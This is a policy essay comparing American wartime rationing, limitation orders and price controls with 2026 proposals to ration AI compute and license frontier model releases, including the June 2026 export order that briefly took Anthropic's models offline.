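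The Chip Security Act, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would help against smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China, were smuggled there through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This happened under a ban, which is much simpler to enforce than a ration because officials only have to check whether a chip is in China. To enforce a ration, they would have to check whether a chip in Virginia is doing the work for which its owner received it, which its location cannot show.

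### What a fixed allotment buys

A destroyer took about as much steel in December 1943 as in January, but training an AI model of a given ability takes less compute every few months because researchers keep finding better methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that such algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

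The Biden administration's 2023 order made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which is a very small amount of compute by today's standards. About 16,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform that many operations in a quarter. That is about a thousandth of the chips running at the end of 2025. An agency rationing millions of chips could prevent a company from doing a training run of that size only by denying it almost all chips.

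On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that Kaplan's figures undermine plans for an international agreement enforced by inspectors who monitor large chip clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models and that the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov is right about the wording, but a treaty built around a fixed number of operations would still soon be out of date.

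Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company with a fixed ration could do after a year what would have taken six times as much compute at the start. This probably understates how well rationing would work. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help a lot in very large training runs and hardly at all in small ones, so a company stuck at one size would miss some of the gains. Davidson thinks the effect is small, though, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs do not grow much in between.

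*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) takes the argument against controlling compute furthest. It points out that Chinese firms trained excellent models on chips that American rules allowed them to buy, and that the Ukrainian military uses cheap hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. It concludes that limits on compute miss many of the most dangerous uses. This is a good objection to rationing compute to keep weapons out of people's hands, but a weaker one to rationing it among American hospitals, soldiers and software companies, which need the chips to run models for large numbers of people.

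A ration would also slow research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for it, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, if officials halved a company's research compute and its labour stayed the same, progress would slow by about 27 percent. To halve progress, they would have to cut compute by nearly four-fifths.

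But AI now does part of the labour, and it runs on the same chips as the experiments. If AI did all of the labour, halving the compute for both would halve progress. Rationing would therefore slow progress more as AI took over more of the research, which is when people who favour slowing it would most want to. The formula is only a convenient guess at how research works, and Tadepalli offers it as one of several possible models.

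### Eight months

The CMP took eight months to go from announcement to full force. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how fast models' *time horizons* are growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 4.7 times in eight months, and the longest that METR reports for a public model would rise from 27 hours to about 126 hours, or more than three working weeks.

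In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which implies growth of roughly 4 to 5.5 times over eight months. The individual time horizons are much less certain, so the 126-hour figure is only a rough guide.

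Compute supply would also grow. If it grew 2.5 times a year, factories would be shipping about 85 percent more compute per quarter by the time the plan took full effect. Officials would have designed the plan around claims from a year when people used AI much less. Even one quarter would be a long time, because time horizons would grow about 1.8 times during each allotment.

A compute plan need not take eight months, however. A compute board would have less teaching to do than the War Production Board had, because it could deal with a few dozen large firms that already bill by the hour. It could also use AI to check their returns. The slow parts would be agreeing on who should get what and defending the plan in court. Meanwhile, the government could order the cloud companies to reserve a share of their computing hours for urgent public uses. The companies could do that in days, since reassigning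 a rented chip usually takes only a software change.

### Partial rations

Several governments already give away small amounts of compute. America's National AI Research Resource provides researchers with computers and other help, and Congress approved $30 million to keep it going through the 2026 budget year. CNAS calculates that the private sector is spending about $23,000 on AI for every dollar of that. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and in 2025 the government promised to expand the programme at least twentyfold by 2030. Committees judge the applications to both schemes, which gives officials a little practice in dividing compute by merit, but neither scheme takes compute away from companies.

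Congress has also considered giving American buyers priority. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defence bill. It would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. The rule that now allows H200 sales to China includes a milder requirement that exporters certify the shipments will not divert capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company can honestly certify this, because the H200 uses the same scarce factory capacity as newer chips.

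The closest thing to an international ration was the Biden administration's framework of January 2025, which set compute quotas for many countries. Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the framework, calling it a burden on industry and a cause of diplomatic trouble. Gupta and Reddie blame the quick reversal on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm the quotas were meant to prevent, but the change of president explains it at least as well.

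In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls from chips to rented computing time. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) describes the interim rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier and was later reinstated. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Since 19 November a company has needed a licence for advanced chips in any data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to Chinese firms. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. To enforce the rule, officials will need records of who rents compute from whom, and they would need the same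 records to ration computing time domestically.

The clearest American case of officials treating one company's compute as scarce concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. In April 2026 about 50 organisations had access, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. An anonymous administration official said the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. The Wall Street Journal, which had the story first, reported that David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. They feared that more users would interfere with the government's own use of the model.

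Anthropic replied in a statement to Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 support the officials' comparison, putting Anthropic at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They don't show whether 70 more customers would have slowed anyone down. The officials also worried about the security risks of a model that could attack computer systems, so nobody outside can tell how much the shortage mattered. If it did matter, the White House was claiming priority on a private company's compute without a published order, a stated quantity or any right of appeal, all of which the CMP had provided in some form.

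The scenario *AI 2027*, which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, goes much further. In the branch where the United States slows down to make its AI safe, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to the front-runner. The front-runner's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

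The numbers would be hard to reach today, because all five leading American developers together used only about 38 percent at the end of 2025. The president would also have to take chips from Google's and Meta's other businesses or from cloud customers. But the transfer might be quick, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and an official could move much of it by ordering a few cloud companies to reassign it. The government could not have moved a shipyard's steel that easily in 1943, and a company that rents its chips has much less time to object.

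## Bans on civilian production, and limits on AI deployment

American officials used *limitation orders* to cap or ban production of particular goods, because rationing metal did not by itself stop a manufacturer with a warehouse full of it from making refrigerators. A War Production Board (1942) list of orders in force marks them with the letter L, alongside M orders for raw materials, P orders for priority ratings and E orders for equipment such as machine tools. The L series eventually ran past 300 and covered radios, bicycles, metal toys and, most importantly, cars.

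### The quarrel over cars in 1941

American companies built about 3.8 million cars in 1941. Before the war the industry had used roughly a fifth of the country's steel and four-fifths of its rubber, so cutting car production was an obvious way to free both.

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed using the industry's spare capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. The companies replied that only about a tenth of their machine tools would suit aircraft work. In April 1941 Knudsen, who had run General Motors before moving to Washington, persuaded the companies to build 20 percent fewer cars in the model year starting that August. In July Henderson, at the rival office for civilian supply, called for a 50 percent cut.

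Knudsen's side argued that few defence contracts had reached the car towns yet, so a sudden cut would put people out of work without producing any weapons. Henderson thought the companies would never make room for defence work while cars were selling so well. In August officials settled on cutting car production by about a quarter for the first four months and by more than 40 percent for the whole year.

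Knudsen was right about the layoffs, which came early in 1942. But the companies were wrong about their machines. By a common estimate, they converted about two-thirds of them once they had to. Part of their reluctance came from competition. If Ford had given up a car plant in 1941 while Chevrolet kept building cars, Ford might never have won those customers back, a risk that a ban on all carmakers removed.

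### The ban

*The Auto Industry Goes to War* reports that the US government froze all sales of new cars on 1 January 1942, although local rationing boards could let people who had already signed contracts take delivery. The Office of Production Management announced that civilian production would end within weeks. The Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942) reported that the Canadian government would allow almost no civilian production after 31 March.

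Nelson issued the American order later in January, soon after he became chairman of the War Production Board. The ban was due to start on the 15th, but more than 400 dealers appealed to the House Small Business Committee, and officials moved the date to 2 February (Seton Hall University, 1942). Carmakers built roughly 220,000 cars in the last few weeks, and the final one came off the line on 10 February.

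Even the army could not order new cars. Nelson expected to meet its needs from January's output and from new cars that the government had told dealers to store, according to the press dispatch *Halt in Manufacture*. About half a million new cars were left. Officials held some back for later years and rationed the rest to people such as doctors, police officers and essential war workers, who applied to a local board. By 1944 only a few tens of thousands remained. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* dates the return of production to October 1945, but Ford had resumed building civilian cars in July.

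The car industry went on to make about a fifth of American war goods by value, including tanks, aircraft engines and whole bombers, but this took time. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, delivered only 56 aircraft in 1942 and did not reach one an hour until 1944. The plant was also new, and the government paid for it. In cases like that, the ban on cars freed up engineers, managers and workers more than factory space.

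### Locomotives

Some limitation orders restricted production without stopping it. *War Production Board*, a railway historian's account, describes Limitation Order 97 of 4 April 1942, which required locomotive builders to get the board's approval before committing to any production. Four days later, officials met the railway industry's advisory committee and decided which builder would make what.

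A wartime order assigned General Motors the diesel locomotives that hauled freight over long distances, while its main rivals mostly built steam engines and small diesels for moving wagons around yards. After the war the railways switched to diesel and General Motors dominated the market. Its rivals blamed the order, but General Motors had been selling its freight diesel since 1939 and already had the better product, so the order probably only widened its lead. A licensing agency that let one AI company go ahead while others waited could widen that company's lead in the same way within a few months.

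### Exemptions, appeals and penalties

Officials usually began with a quota, often a percentage of what each firm had made in an earlier period. They then lowered it, and for many goods they ended production. Most orders exempted work for the army, the navy and the Allies.

A firm that thought an order unfair could write to the War Production Board, which had issued it, and argue that compliance would cause "exceptional and unreasonable hardship". The firm normally had to obey the order while it waited for a decision. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to a year. The board could also cut the offender off from rationed materials, which was often the worse punishment because a factory without steel had to close. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of penalty in 1944 against a fuel-oil dealer who had ignored the coupon rules.

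### Why the bans held

American firms built only 139 cars in 1943, so the ban on civilian car production was almost completely effective. Cars are hard to hide, and harder to sell in secret when every owner has to register them. Officials had few firms to watch, because General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made about nine-tenths of American cars. Firms also needed an allotment to get steel. And they could profit from making weapons instead, since the government wanted their labour and management for that work.

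Customers could wait, too. Americans owned nearly 30 million cars, most of which would run for several more years if people could get tyres and petrol. Dealers had no war contracts to replace lost sales, and they lobbied Congress for a delay.

A much smaller ban failed without these supports. In January 1943 the Agriculture Department stopped bakers from selling sliced bread, partly to save wrapping paper. There were thousands of bakers, nobody offered them other work, and the savings were hard to explain to people who used sliced bread every day. The department dropped the ban in March.

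### The release controls of June 2026

At the start of 2026, the American government had no standing procedure for keeping an AI model off the market. By the end of June, it had held back the newest models of two leading companies.

Early that month President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days. An analysis in Just Security points out that the order explicitly created no licensing requirement and could not lawfully have done so, because it cited no statute that would support one.

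On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected customers and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards, for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the reason was apparently that Amazon had reported a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

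Under the *deemed exports* rule in export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. The order on foreign access therefore required Anthropic to stop serving foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. It therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains.

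On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor reported the announcement in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) and thought such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions on Anthropic by letter on 30 June, 18 days after the order. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Fable 5 was available again the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

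### Whether this amounts to licensing

Four days after the Commerce order, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the framework was "voluntary" in name only and amounted to a licensing system.

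The argument for calling the arrangement licensing is that a company will show its model to the government first because it knows Commerce can pull the model after release, when that would hurt customers most. OpenAI's staged release looks like an example. But no rule obliges a company to take part, and one export order and one negotiated release are a small sample. The voluntary reading became harder to defend in early December, when a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

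The stronger complaint is that the June order lacked the rules a licensing system would have had. Transformer called it "the worst version" of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold or formal test. In 1942, by contrast, the War Production Board printed every order with its number and dates and updated the list each week, so manufacturers knew what they could not make and where to send objections. Anthropic had less legal recourse, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that is a slow and narrow way to contest an order that lasts 18 days.

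The defence of the June order is that the government had to act quickly. If the jailbreak let strangers use the model to break into computer systems, a careful hearing would have come too late. The government has published nothing that shows whether the jailbreak allowed this.

### Three proposals

Almost no one in the debate now defends the June procedure as a permanent system. Two bills and a plan from the head of one company would replace it with a more regular process.

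The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set out a plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills.

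| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a limit | Deploying a new model, inside the company or outside; also an emergency | Releasing an advanced model | Using a much stronger model to help build the next one |
| Who decides | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block | Independent organisations test; a Commerce regulator approves | The law sets the wait; somebody must judge what is "much stronger" |
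| How long it lasts | Until the model meets government standards | Until approval | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| How a company appeals | Sponsors promise "due process" | Ordinary court review, unless the law provides otherwise | Ordinary court review of any agency order |

The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. That is quite close to a wartime quota, but officials in 1941 could count cars, while AI regulators would have to measure "growth in capabilities" with tests that are becoming too easy for the models. Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to enforce but would become less effective as algorithms improve.

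Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace METR has measured, the length of software task that models can complete would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to more than 800, or about five months of a person's full-time work. The emergency power would start almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", backed by civil penalties. For the first year and a half, the government would have little more than this power, which is roughly what it had in June, but with a statute behind it.

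MONITOR is the most familiar kind of licensing, in which nothing goes on sale until the regulator approves it. The company bears the cost of delay, so it has a reason to hand over its evidence quickly. The system also depends heavily on the regulator's staffing. If applications pile up, as the War Production Board's priority forms did, every model waits, including harmless ones.

Amodei's waiting period addresses a narrower danger, that a new model speeds up the creation of its successor before anyone understands the new model. The wait has a fixed length, so officials cannot prolong it by acting slowly. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days, and each has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help with the next. Even if all research stopped during the wait, progress would slow by only a quarter to a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because staff could continue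 research with the previous model. The wait would be useful only if outside testers could learn something important during it.

Amodei wants other measures alongside the wait, including outside testing and government power to block risky training. But company proposals need careful reading. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

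A fourth text, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, has a more detailed appeal procedure, which is also more generous than any that wartime manufacturers had. Under the July version, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a company facing an order would get an expedited hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to prove the case, followed by court review. Daily fines would discourage the company from ignoring the order in the meantime.

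But that version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, so they would probably have fallen outside the definition. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends using compute only as a first screen and then testing for dangerous abilities, partly because further training can change what a model can do while using too little compute to cross any threshold. This approach seems right, although it gives officials more discretion and companies less certainty.

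### Copies, rivals and internal use

The wartime ban on civilian car production saved about a ton of steel for each car not built. A trained AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, although running it for millions of customers takes a great deal of compute. Holding a model back frees that compute but recovers little of what the company has already spent on training. If someone steals the file or the company publishes it, no later order can bring it back.

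Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these *open-weight* models and run them on rented or private computers, and the best ones are now Chinese. The White House framework leaves open models out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two of the leading Chinese models. Export law is also a poor tool, since it generally does not cover software that its maker has already published.

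Chinese models are some months behind, which puts a rough time limit on any American ban meant to keep a dangerous ability from the public. If a company holds back a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, defenders get those months to repair their systems, but after that a similar ability will probably be available for download. A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the gap, but a two-year ban would outlast it unless China agreed to one as well. The 1942 ban on civilian car production did not have this problem, because Americans could not import German cars instead.

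A company can also obey a ban on release while letting thousands of its own staff and software agents use the model. Such use might be more dangerous than public release if the worry is AI that improves AI, and customers would not notice it. The SAFE draft's evaluators are meant to see it, and they would need access to the company's computing records as well as a place to work on site. A rule that covers only release might even lead a company to keep its best models private for longer.

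In other ways AI is easier to control than cars were. Only a few companies train the strongest models, and they run them in data centres and sell access over the internet without giving customers the model files. Stopping car production left 30 million cars on the road, but when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, every customer lost it the same day because none could have hoarded copies.

That power can cause a harm that the car ban did not. A family that could not buy a new car in 1942 kept its old one, but a hospital that had built its record system around Fable 5 lost a working tool in the June recall and could move to an older model only if its software allowed. A ban before release avoids this harm, which is a good argument for requiring approval in advance rather than relying on recalls. Officials could also reduce the damage of a recall by making companies keep the previous model running,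 so that users have a fallback, as drivers had their old cars.

Ford got bomber contracts to replace its car production, but AI companies would get no comparable work to replace a model they held back. They could still sell their previous model, so a short delay would cost them much less than the wartime ban cost car dealers. A long delay would give them a strong reason to challenge it in court.

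### What the Constitution allows

One constitutional objection would concern who may create a licence. The steel seizure case showed that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take control of private industry, even while American troops are fighting abroad. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Enacting a bill like SAFE or MONITOR would largely remove this problem, but an export order aimed at one company's domestic customers is much more open to challenge on these grounds.

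The other objection is based on the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from publishing something before anyone has shown in court that it is unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it allowed licensing only if the censor must prove its case and decide quickly, and a court can promptly review the decision. Trahan's July procedure has most of these features, while the June order had none of them.

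Courts have not settled whether any of this applies to AI models. The closest case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code that the government treated as a controlled export. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that the export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which voided the ruling, and the government loosened its rules before the judges could decide.

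More recent cases lean the other way. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok, which about 170 million Americans used, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court upheld the law because it accepted the government's concern about China collecting those users' data. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

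The First Amendment argument is probably strongest for an open-weight developer, who is publishing something, weaker for a company selling access to a service, and weakest against a rule about using a model inside the company to build another one. Open-weight models, which are already the hardest to recall, would therefore also be the hardest to restrict, while Amodei's waiting period and the SAFE draft's internal tests would be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge.

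From January 1943, wartime officials used Limitation Order L-240 to cap how much paper newspapers could use, though publishers could appeal for more. The cap was measured in tons and did not depend on what the newspapers printed. A limit on an AI company's compute would be similar, but a rule that blocked a model because of what it might tell a user about viruses would depend on content, and judges would scrutinize it much more closely.

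## Price ceilings and consumer rationing

The bans on civilian production left shops with less to sell while war contracts gave customers more money to spend. *Fighting Inflation*, another chapter of the Budget Bureau's history, estimates that in 1942 Americans would have wanted to buy about $17 billion more than the shops could supply. In peacetime, higher prices would have drawn more goods onto the market, but material quotas prevented that. In an example from a later chapter, a factory with a quota of 25,000 pressure cookers could not make any more, however high the price went.

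The government also worried that inflation would raise its own costs. In December 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the Office of Price Administration (OPA), told a Senate committee that rising prices would use up about $13 billion of the $67 billion Congress had authorised for arms.

### The American ceilings

Bernard Baruch, who had led the War Industries Board in the First World War, wanted a single ceiling over all prices, wages and rents, so that every group made the same sacrifice. Henderson preferred selective ceilings, which cap individual prices when they rise too fast. Selective ceilings left other prices free to rise where the government wanted more output, and they suited a country still at peace. Until he had legal powers, Henderson could only ask firms to hold their prices, and those that agreed earned less than rivals that refused.

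The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 gave him the powers but weakened them for food, which made up about a third of the cost-of-living index. Farm groups measured prices against *parity*, the price at which a crop would buy as much as it had in 1909–14. The Act banned a ceiling on any farm product until its price reached 110 percent of parity or certain past prices, whichever was highest. This threshold averaged 116 percent of parity.

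On 28 April 1942 the OPA issued the General Maximum Price Regulation, which covered nearly everything else an ordinary household bought. Each seller's ceiling was the highest price he had charged in March. According to a wartime report in FRASER, the St. Louis Fed's document archive, living costs rose 1.1 percent a month before the regulation and 0.5 percent a month in the months after it.

Half a percent a month is still about 6 percent a year, and much of the trouble came from the exempt foods, whose prices rose 3.5 percent a month that summer. The regulation also held shopkeepers to old ceilings while their costs rose. One grocer could charge no more than $1.75 for a case of asparagus that now cost $2 wholesale. Canners and distributors threatened to stop selling, and the OPA let prices rise to get the 1942 crop into shops.

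The OPA could not enforce the rules it had announced. Its lawyers wrote regulations that the public struggled to understand, and many of its district offices were officially open but not functioning. A shopper could not easily find out what her grocer had charged in March.

Taxes did too little to reduce consumer spending. Several of Roosevelt's advisers wanted a sales tax and compulsory saving, but the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, opposed both. The tax law of October 1942 would cover about 26 percent of American war spending, compared with 53 percent in Britain and 55 percent in Canada. The OPA's *Third Quarterly Report for the Period Ended October 31, 1942* (GovInfo) compared the general price ceiling to a "thinly held" line whose reinforcements had never come.

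Congress let the Office of Price Administration (OPA) cap most farm prices that month, but living costs rose another 6.2 percent between September 1942 and April 1943 by the Budget Bureau's figure, with fresh fruit and vegetables up 58 percent. *The Essential Role of Subsidies in the Stabilization Program* (OPA, 1944) puts the rise in living costs at 5.3 percent. Henderson resigned in December 1942, amid charges that his agency had lost the Democrats seats in Congress. Many businesses took his resignation as a sign that the government was about to relax the ceilings and flooded the OPA with requests for higher prices.

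On 8 April 1943 Roosevelt issued what people called the hold-the-line order. It told officials to put ceilings on everything that affected the cost of living and to allow only the increases the law required. The OPA made three practical changes over the next few months:

- It replaced the March prices with ceilings in dollars and cents. By the end of June it had set them for about 1,000 grocery items in some 200 cities, so a shopper could compare the official price with the one on the shelf.
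- It cut the retail prices of meat, butter and coffee by about 10 percent and paid processors a subsidy to cover the difference.
- It stepped up enforcement, after finding that food prices in law-abiding shops averaged 5 percent above the ceilings.

By April 1944 food subsidies were costing $1.35 billion a year. The OPA calculated that without them consumers and the government would have paid at least $1.82 billion more for food. One reason was that shops priced bread in whole cents, so an extra half-cent in costs would have raised the price of a loaf by a full cent. The OPA was defending its own programme, but the logic is sound where sellers add a percentage to their costs or round up. Many in Congress disliked the subsidies, and Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have ended many of them.

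### Coupons, points and local boards

After Pearl Harbor, the OPA and the state governors set up about 8,000 local boards to ration tyres, and the same boards later handled cars, sugar and petrol. Sugar was fairly simple to ration because everyone could have the same amount, but petrol was harder. In 1942 officials tried cutting every filling station's deliveries by the same percentage, which left some stations with more than they could sell and others with far too little. Coupons solved this because petrol then went to the stations where drivers used them.

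Canned food came in too many kinds to ration each one separately. From March 1943 the OPA gave every American, including babies, 48 points a month to spend on it. Suppose a tin of peaches and a tin of beans each sell for 15 cents and require 12 points. If the peaches sell out and the beans do not, officials can raise peaches to 18 points and cut beans to 8. Shoppers then switch to beans without any change in price, and a rich family has no more points per person than a poor one.

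Britain had introduced points fifteen months earlier. The 1940s Experiment's *Rationing in the UK* (2022) dates the first fixed rations, of butter, bacon and sugar, to January 1940, with meat, tea and fats following that year. In November 1941, a member of Parliament complained that the government had held prices down but got another form of inflation, "shop shortages and queues" (Hansard, 1941). The points scheme, which covered many other foods, began the next month.

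### Britain's subsidies and Canada's single ceiling

British ministers concentrated on the official cost-of-living index. In his April 1941 budget speech the Chancellor, Sir Kingsley Wood, promised to hold it between 25 and 30 percent above its pre-war level, mostly by subsidising essential goods. Two years later, according to Hansard (1943), he told the Commons that it had never risen more than 30 percent above that level. But the index was still based on what working-class families had bought before the First World War, so the government could steady it by subsidising those goods while other prices rose. Economists' later indexes, which cover a wider range of goods, show prices about 50 percent higher in 1945 than in 1939.

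Canada had also tried selective ceilings, and gave them up sooner than the United States did. The Government of Canada's *Price Control and Rationing*, a royal commission's account, explains that if officials cap only the necessities, makers of less useful goods can charge what they like, and workers and materials drift towards them. The uncapped prices also raise the cost of making the capped goods. In October 1941 the prime minister, Mackenzie King, announced a ceiling on nearly all goods, many services and rents from 1 December, at the highest prices charged in the four weeks to 11 October. The government also controlled wages, and instead of exempting farmers it paid them about $20 million and subsidised the transport of animal feed.

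Higgins (1944), in *The Financial System and the War*, describes how the Canadian government kept the ceiling workable. When costs rose, it usually paid subsidies at the stage of production with the fewest firms, often the importer or first processor, which limited the paperwork. But Canada, like Britain, also managed the cost-of-living index itself. Workers were due a pay bonus whenever the index rose by a point, and in December 1942 the government subsidised milk, oranges, tea and coffee expressly to avoid triggering one.

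The table gives official consumer prices in each phase as yearly rates.

| Country and phase | Rise in consumer prices, % a year |
|---|---|
| United States, January–May 1942, mostly selective ceilings | nearly 13 |
| United States, May–October 1942, general ceiling | about 6 |
| United States, September 1942–April 1943 | 9 to 11 |
| United States, May 1943–February 1946, hold-the-line policy | 1.2 |
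| Canada, August 1939–October 1941, selective ceilings | about 6.5 |
| Canada, October 1941–April 1945, overall ceiling | about 0.8 |
| Britain, April 1941–April 1943, subsidised index | 2 or less |

Canada had the best result, but its price ceiling probably wasn't the only reason. Higgins calculates that Canada paid for about half of all government spending out of taxes and other current revenue. The supply of consumer goods also did not fall, because the country had many idle workers and factories in 1939.

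### What the official figures missed

A seller who can't raise his price can make the product worse. In an article for Econlib, an economics reference site, the historian Hugh Rockoff gives the examples of fattier hamburger, smaller chocolate bars, and landlords who stopped maintaining their houses. Some shops sold a scarce item only to customers who also bought something they did not want. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *One hundred years of price change* explains that the bureau's wartime index captured some of these changes. When a packet of corn flakes shrank from eight ounces to six, the bureau counted it as a price rise, but it could not adjust for thinner cloth or tougher meat.

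By the end of 1943, American union leaders claimed that living costs had risen 43.5 percent since January 1941, not the official 23.4 percent. A committee of economists under Wesley Mitchell thought the official figure was too low by only three to five points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites a similar estimate, that falling quality hid a price rise of about 5 percent over the whole war. Even if all of that rise had come after May 1943, yearly inflation for that period would have been about 3 percent instead of 1.2 percent, still far below the 1942 rate.

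Black markets are harder to measure, because buyers and sellers hid what they paid. Meat was the worst case. IU Pressbooks' *Black Markets during World War II* credits the Agriculture Department with estimating that a fifth of all meat went through the black market and that 90 percent of wholesale and slaughterhouse sales broke the ceilings. The book is a weak source, and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the illegal sales were small overcharges by ordinary firms. A critical article by Robert Higgs for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, cites an estimate that the government charged one business in fifteen with illegal sales and gave some kind of warning to one in five.

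The British cheated on wartime price controls less than Americans did. Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, concluded that this was mainly because Britain controlled its economy more tightly. It regulated each stage of production, cut the number of products, and spent relatively more on enforcement. For example, the British government wrote specifications for plain "Utility" clothes and set their prices, so a manufacturer who used cheaper cloth was breaking a written standard. American clothing makers had many more styles and could stop making the cheap ones.

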